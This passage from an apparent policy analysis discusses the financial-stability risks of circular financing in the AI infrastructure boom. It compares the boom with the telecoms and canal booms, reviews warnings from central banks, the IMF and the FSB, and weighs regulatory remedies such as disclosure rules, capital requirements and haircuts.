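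AI suppliers have also mostly bought shares, while Lucent and Nortel mostly made loans. Shares are riskier for the supplier but safer for the customer's lenders. Suppose a supplier puts $1bn into a customer that also owes banks $2bn, and the customer fails with assets worth $1.5bn. If the supplier made a loan that ranks equally with the banks' loans, each lender gets back half, and the banks lose $1bn. If the supplier bought shares, it loses its $1bn, but the banks lose only $500m. A shareholder also cannot threaten to call in a loan, as Lucent could with Winstar. Nvidia's guarantees remove some of this difference, since they closely resemble those Lucent gave its customers' lenders.

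AI companies are using the chips they buy, and AI labs pay extra for computing power at short notice. This is the strongest argument against comparing the AI boom to the telecoms boom, when Winstar bought equipment it had no use for. By 2001, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Nortel Struggles to Recover Its Worth*, "too much optical fibre was laid, and too many switches produced". But telecoms suppliers were also busy until shortly before the crash. Lucent increased production in the year to September 2000 to meet current and expected orders, and its revenue fell by 26% the following year.

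If AI companies build too much, the chips will lose value faster than fibre did. Narron and Skeie, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cite fibre as an investment that may have been "premature, but perhaps prudent in the long run". Fibre could lie unused in the ground for years until people needed it, whereas a chip may be outdated in four or five years. But many of the companies that laid the fibre went bankrupt despite its long life, and later owners bought it cheaply. Lenders to neoclouds at least tend to demand repayment within a few years, while the chips are still worth something.

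### The booms that ended quietly

The BIS studied only the famous crashes. People remember the investment booms that ended badly, so this sample overstates how often booms end in a recession. If 20 new technologies attract heavy investment and four of the booms end in a recession, the true rate is one in five, but someone who studies only those four will find a recession every time.

Cranmer, the BIS's source for canals, found three cycles of canal investment, and the BIS used the second, which was the most violent. In the first, spending halved between 1830 and 1831 without a financial crisis like the one that followed the second. The third faded gradually in the late 1850s. Cranmer also thought that the canals begun in the first cycle were by far the most successful. The profits of the Erie Canal, which opened in 1825, encouraged other states to copy it, often in places with much less traffic.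 The early success of AI products could mislead investors in the same way, even if the first data centres are very profitable.

Even among booms that relied heavily on borrowing, which might seem the best comparison for AI because debt spreads losses, the outcomes have varied widely. The second canal boom left several states in default and helped to bring down banks. The US shale oil boom of the 2010s was also financed largely by debt. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, dozens of drillers went bankrupt and their bondholders lost billions of dollars, but the United States did not have a recession.

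## Judgements of other authorities and proposed remedies

Whether an AI bust would end like the canal boom or the shale boom depends partly on how much today's lenders can afford to lose, and their supervisors know this better than outsiders do. In November 2026 the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) each discussed circular financing in a half-yearly report on financial stability. All three treated it as a possible weakness and judged their own banks to be in good health.

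### The Bank of England and the November sell-off

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is mainly concerned that AI firms now raise money in so many markets that trouble in one is more likely to spread to the others. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5tn over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt.

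The Bank of England now puts the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4tn, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. It is not an estimate of losses, since most of these obligations cost lenders nothing as long as the hyperscalers keep paying.

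In the Bank's account of a severe shock, investors who have borrowed heavily lose money on AI shares and have to raise cash. They sell whatever they can, including government bonds, so losses spread to markets unrelated to AI.

In the week before the report came out, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4tn of market value, and prices then partly recovered. Some hedge funds cut their borrowing, which made the price swings larger, but the Bank found little effect on other markets. This is encouraging, but it shows only how markets reacted to a short fall in share prices. The BIS is more worried about the effects of suppliers losing orders and being unable to repay their loans, which would take months to appear.

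### The Federal Reserve's two readings

The Hong Kong article *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* (now財經) summarises the account of circular financing in the Fed's report of 13 November. Large companies use long contracts, leases and guarantees to help smaller developers borrow, and hyperscalers and chip designers often buy shares in the same projects. The Chinese business news site Yicai adds that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral for loans.

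The Fed thinks that in a downturn the large companies might absorb the losses and so protect the rest of the financial system, or they might turn out to owe far more than the debt on their balance sheets. Both could happen at once, as with Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave, which protects lenders by moving some of their losses to Nvidia.

Reports differ on how much the large companies might owe. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) describes $3tn of commitments that seven companies do not record as debt on their balance sheets. According to now財經, the $3tn includes debt as well as guarantees and leases that have not started. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the debt on seven technology companies' balance sheets at just over $800bn. If now財經 is right and these are the same seven companies, about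 $2.2tn of the total is off their balance sheets.

The Fed also measured banks' exposure, which the BIS had left out. The largest US banking groups have close to $1tn of exposure to companies and vehicles involved in financing AI computing. This broad figure covers utilities and large technology firms as well as data-centre developers and private credit vehicles.

In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks lost about $550bn in a hypothetical severe recession and still met their minimum capital requirements. Losses from AI alone would reach that level only if the banks lost more than half of the $1tn. But an AI bust might well come with a recession, so AI losses would add to losses on mortgages, credit cards and other business loans.

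Yicai reports that the Fed considered banks sound and judged household debt, business debt and the risk of lenders suddenly losing their funding to be moderate. Hedge funds' borrowing was the highest since the data began in 2013. The Fed compared data-centre investment to the telecoms boom and thought it might soon outpace that boom, although the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their borrowing until this year.

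Much of the press coverage concerned a survey in the same report. According to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026), 87% of respondents named AI as a significant risk, up from 50% in spring. The headline overstates this result, because respondents mentioned AI most often but thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could do the most harm. The 87% also includes people worried about AI-driven cyberattacks or high share prices, as well as those worried about financing. The responses are the views of the Fed's contacts in finance and elsewhere, not the Fed's own judgement.

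### The ECB, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) argues that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". This is closer to the critics' main complaint than anything in the BIS report, which focused on hidden terms. If nobody knows how much demand depends on suppliers' money, share prices could fall a long way once that money stops.

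The ECB thinks euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but could suffer through their close ties to non-banks. The Fed's $1tn figure sounds much more alarming, though part of the difference may be that it includes ordinary credit to large companies. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB named two possible triggers for a fall in AI shares: worries about financing, and competition from cheaper AI models. Cheaper models could hurt lenders even if AI became more widely used, because customers might pay the expensive labs less.

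The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was the least worried of these authorities in the spring. In its April 2026 financial stability assessment, it warned that a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment and reduce the value of firms that relied on circular financing, but said the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October, according to Stan's article, the IMF had counted $1.4tn of circular deals and was warning that they could deepen a market correction.

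The IMF has also estimated the effect of a smaller shock. In January 2026 it calculated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter financial conditions, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. That would be a slowdown rather than a crisis, but the estimate did not include the credit freeze that the BIS describes.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries. Its October 2025 report on AI examined the risk that banks and other financial firms come to depend on the same few AI suppliers. This is a separate problem from AI financing, so the report is not evidence for or against the BIS's warning.

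The authorities' largest figures measure different things and overlap heavily.

| Figure | Authority | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $4tn | Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments |
| More than $3tn | Federal Reserve | Large companies' debts, guarantees and future leases for AI infrastructure |
| $1.4tn | IMF | Circular AI deals |
| Nearly $1tn | Federal Reserve | Large US banks' exposure to firms and vehicles in AI computing finance |

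If Meta signs a lease on a data centre that a bank has helped to finance, the lease could appear in both of the first two totals and the bank's loan in the last. Adding the totals would then count the same building three times.

### How independent the warnings are

The agreement among central banks is weaker evidence than it looks. The heads of the Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England sit on the BIS's board, and the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, also chairs the FSB. The BIS's June report used data from the IMF, the Fed and the Bank of England. The authorities also rely largely on the same company filings and news reports for information about the AI deals, so if those sources exaggerate the size of a deal, several authorities may repeat the mistake.

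The Fed's survey has a similar problem, because it took place in September and October, after the BIS published its warning. Many respondents had probably read about it, so some of the increase from 50% to 87% may reflect the warnings of other authorities.

The figure for US banks' exposure is probably the most independent evidence, because supervisors can ask banks for information that nobody else sees. It supports the BIS's claim that banks are heavily exposed, but it doesn't show how much they would lose.

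### The case that shareholders would bear the losses

In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said the AI boom might end in a crash like that of the dotcom companies. He thought a crash was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because companies had not financed the boom with debt, so shareholders would bear most of the losses.

This argument has become weaker since then. Yicai reports that debt issued for advanced computing exceeded $680bn by October 2026, against about $130bn in the whole of 2023. Such borrowing now makes up about 31% of the bonds issued by financially sound companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6%. (The Bank of England's much lower figure of 8% counts only hyperscalers' bonds.)

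Sceptics can still point out that the companies owing most of this debt are very profitable, which fits the Fed's more hopeful reading. The November sell-off also slightly supports the sceptics' view.

Losses that stay with shareholders could still cause a recession. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dotcom bust would cost US households more than $20tn and foreign investors more than $15tn. The fall in November was about a ninth of that and partly reversed. A recession that starts with lower household spending would be serious, but would not confirm the BIS's claim about a credit freeze.

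Alternatively, only part of the sector may be in a bubble. Faisal reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%. Investors clearly see a real chance that CoreWeave will default, but they still lend to the largest hyperscalers at low rates. If the trouble stays among neoclouds, their lenders could lose heavily without a general crisis.

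The lenders may be hard to identify. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly been trying to sell portfolios of AI-related loans. Such sales make the banks safer, but the buyers may be funds that disclose less.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The failure of a large neocloud would be the best test of whether the BIS or the sceptics are right. If the BIS is right, companies outside AI would, within weeks or months, find it harder to borrow. If the sceptics are right, the neocloud's lenders and shareholders would lose money, but a company outside AI, such as a supermarket chain with a weak credit rating, could still borrow on much the same terms as before.

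A cut in lending to companies outside the AI industry would not alone prove that AI losses had spread, because a recession would also make lenders cautious. Researchers could compare two similar companies outside the industry, one that borrows from a fund with many AI loans and one that borrows from a fund with few. If only the first loses its credit, the fund's AI losses are the likely reason. The comparison requires data on individual loans, which private credit funds seldom publish.

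Regulators can test for weaknesses before a failure occurs. In December 2025 the Bank of England began an exercise in which banks, private credit funds and other investors work out how they would respond to a severe downturn. The Bank can then check whether their plans are compatible. For example, five funds cannot all raise cash by selling loans to one another.

To isolate the effect of circular deals, researchers would also need to see whether a lab's orders fall when its supplier stops investing.

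### What the BIS wants regulators to do

The BIS's recommendations concern the banks and funds that would suffer if circular deals went wrong, and it proposes no rule aimed at the deals themselves. The first four remedies below come from the BIS. The last comes from elsewhere, but would deal most directly with the secrecy that the BIS complains about.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | What it would miss |
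|---|---|---|
| Fuller reporting by NBFIs | Supervisors cannot see who has lent to whom | Stakes and guarantees between AI companies |
| Basel III capital rules | Banks may have too little capital to absorb losses | Lenders that are not banks |
| Minimum haircuts | Heavily indebted investors have to sell other assets | Long-term loans to data centres |
| Tighter liquidity rules for funds | Investors can withdraw money faster than funds can sell loans | Losses on the loans themselves |
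| Company disclosure | Outsiders cannot tell how much demand a supplier has funded | Unlisted companies, unless the rule covers them |

The BIS wants detailed reports on NBFIs' borrowing, their links with banks and their private credit loans. These would help uncover double pledging and show whether many funds depend on the same few borrowers. But Nvidia and Microsoft are not financial firms, so their investments in customers would appear only indirectly, if at all.

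Regulators have made slow progress. The FSB issued recommendations on NBFI borrowing in July 2025, but it can't force countries to adopt them. US regulators approved fuller reporting by private funds in February 2024, then postponed the start three times during 2025 after the industry complained about the cost and difficulty. In June 2024 a US appeals court threw out separate disclosure rules for private funds, ruling that the SEC had exceeded its powers. In Britain, the private capital industry's trade body responded to the Bank of England's December 2025 warning by stressing the industry's "resilience through different economic cycles" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending*, 2025).

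The EU has gone further, with new rules that limit borrowing by funds that make loans. Its members had to apply them from April 2026, though existing funds have longer to comply. For every €100 of investors' money, a fund that lets investors withdraw can generally hold up to €175 of assets, and a closed fund up to €300. These limits reduce the risk that a fund's losses reach the banks that lend to it. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reports that the ECB considers protections against system-wide risks still less developed for non-banks than for banks.

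The BIS urged countries to resist "calls for broad-based deregulation" and finish adopting Basel III, an international agreement on how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. The EU has applied most of the final rules since January 2025, and Britain plans to start in January 2027. US regulators never adopted their 2023 proposal, which would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks had argued that the proposal would make loans more expensive.

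Britain is also reducing banks' overall capital requirements. The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* notes that the Bank's December 2025 warning came with the first such cut since the 2008 crisis. Faisal reports a further planned cut of 0.3 percentage points in November 2026, which could free banks to lend about £100bn more. The Bank argues that British banks are strong and that the change will support growth. That may be true, but the Bank is letting banks hold less capital while warning of more connected risks.

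A haircut is the gap between the value of an asset and the loan a lender will make against it. With a 2% haircut, a hedge fund needs only £2m of its own money to hold £100m of government bonds, and a 2% fall in their price wipes that out. With a 5% haircut it needs £5m, so it can survive a larger fall without having to sell. Larger haircuts would weaken the link between a crash in AI shares and the government bond market.

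The link matters because hedge funds had borrowed nearly £100bn against British government bonds in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal, and much of it had to be renewed very often. But higher haircuts would probably lead hedge funds to buy fewer government bonds, so governments might have to pay more to borrow. The BIS discusses such trade-offs in another chapter of its report.

Liquidity rules deal with funds that promise investors regular withdrawals but own loans they cannot sell quickly. A fund can limit withdrawals or require longer notice. That protects it from having to sell good loans cheaply, but investors who need their money have to wait, and some may avoid such funds.

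### Making the deals themselves visible

A disclosure rule for circular financing could require a supplier to list each large customer it has funded. The list would show the money invested, the guarantees given, the customer's purchases that year and how much of the customer's future commitments is binding. Investors could then work out how much of the supplier's revenue depends on its own money.

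US companies already have to disclose important dealings with related parties, but a supplier with a small or non-voting stake in a customer often does not count as a related party. A rule based only on the size of a stake would be easy to avoid, because a supplier could offer a guarantee or a warrant instead.

Standard-setters have closed a similar disclosure gap before. Some companies arrange for a bank to pay their suppliers early and then repay the bank later, which lets them borrow without reporting the sum as ordinary debt. In 2022 the US accounting standard-setter made companies disclose how much they owe under such schemes. Suppliers' investments in customers are more varied, but most of the information needed to disclose them is already in the companies' records.

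Companies could reasonably object that such a list would reveal their prices to competitors, but regulators could require total payments without the price per chip. Another objection is that OpenAI has no listed shares, so under a rule for listed companies its deals would appear only in its suppliers' disclosures. Those would still reveal a lot, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are all listed.

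Regulators can also demand contracts without publishing them. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in its study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the deals required the labs to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The study was about competition, not financial stability, but it shows that an authority can obtain terms that shareholders never see.

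Banning circular deals would do much more harm. Suppliers often have sound reasons to invest in their customers, as Frost and colleagues argue, so a ban might deprive good companies of funding along with weak ones. It would also do nothing about data-centre loans from lenders with no stake in AI sales.

### Preparing for a bust

Some tools for limiting the damage already exist. British banks hold a buffer of extra capital that the Bank of England can tell them to use in a crisis. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the Bank has kept this buffer at 2%. Since January 2025 the Bank has also had a facility that can lend to insurers and pension funds when the government bond market is under severe stress. It accepts British government bonds as security, so it would help an insurer that needs cash quickly but not one that has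 lost money on a data centre.

AI companies have no equivalent of the plans large banks must write for their own failure. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading lab failed, others would take its place. His argument is reasonable for a single failure, but if several labs ran out of money together, bankruptcy courts would have to decide who could use the data centres and which lenders to pay first, while the labs' customers looked for another supplier.
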